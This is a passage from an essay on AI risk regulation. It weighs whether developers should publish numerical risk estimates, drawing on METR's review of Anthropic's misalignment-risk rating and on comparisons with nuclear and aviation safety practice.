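Companies often rate the risk in words instead. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that claim in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that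 its own methods would detect a higher risk.

The rating has no number, so it is hard to know what the two organisations agree on. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,250 could be called low, and so could a chance of 1 in a billion. The first figure is the low input for extinction, and it is eight times HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public. Two people could accept the rating, each with a different figure in mind, and reach opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic should release its next model.

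METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The risk may not stay low, because Anthropic keeps building more capable models. A regulator that asked only for a probability would not have learned this.

### Whether to require numbers now

People who want governments to require estimates argue that companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they calculate it. A written estimate lets outsiders compare companies and see whether a safeguard is worth its cost. It can also be proved wrong. If a company predicts a tenfold rise in ransomware damage and none appears, it has to revise its risk model, whereas almost no outcome would disprove a prediction of "significant" harm. Campos and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the tolerable level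 of risk, as the FAA does for aircraft, but want developers to publish their own in the meantime.

Opponents fear that estimates would look more accurate than they are. Jackson and colleagues report that some experts doubted, for this reason, whether detailed models were worth building with such poor data. There is also no agreed method that a law could require. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most risk standards for AI were written for systems with a single narrow purpose. If companies could choose their own methods, they could pick whichever gave the lowest estimate of risk.

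The usual reply is that early nuclear estimates were rough too. Murray and colleagues note that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods and learned from failures. The Reactor Safety Study partly supports them, because engineers kept and improved its event trees after the NRC withdrew its support for the study's overall risk estimate.

The comparison between reactors and AI has limits. The reactor study could use records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the most important numbers in AI developers' estimates are opinions. A reactor also stays much the same for forty years, while AI developers release new models every few months. And learning from failures is a poor way to manage a danger that might kill everyone.

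Nuclear regulators combined estimates of probability with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely a failure seems. For example, a reactor must be able to cool its fuel after any single pump fails. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five fields, including aviation, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combined the two. AI developers can't yet offer many guarantees of this kind, because they train their models on data instead of designing each part, and can't fully explain how the result works. An error in an estimate of AI risk is therefore more dangerous than the same error in an estimate for a reactor, which has other protections.

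The NRC tried out its first safety goals without letting them affect licences. As a similar compromise, a government could require AI developers to publish estimates, with ranges and reasons, without penalising high ones. Developers would then have less reason to understate the risk, although they might still worry about bad publicity and lawsuits.

The case for requiring estimates now is strongest for frequent harms, such as ransomware and fraud, because a year or two of data would show which estimates were accurate. For loss of control, a required estimate would mostly reflect what a company's staff believe. Those beliefs are still worth publishing when some staff put the chance of extinction above 10%, but they are not a sound basis for a pass-or-fail limit.
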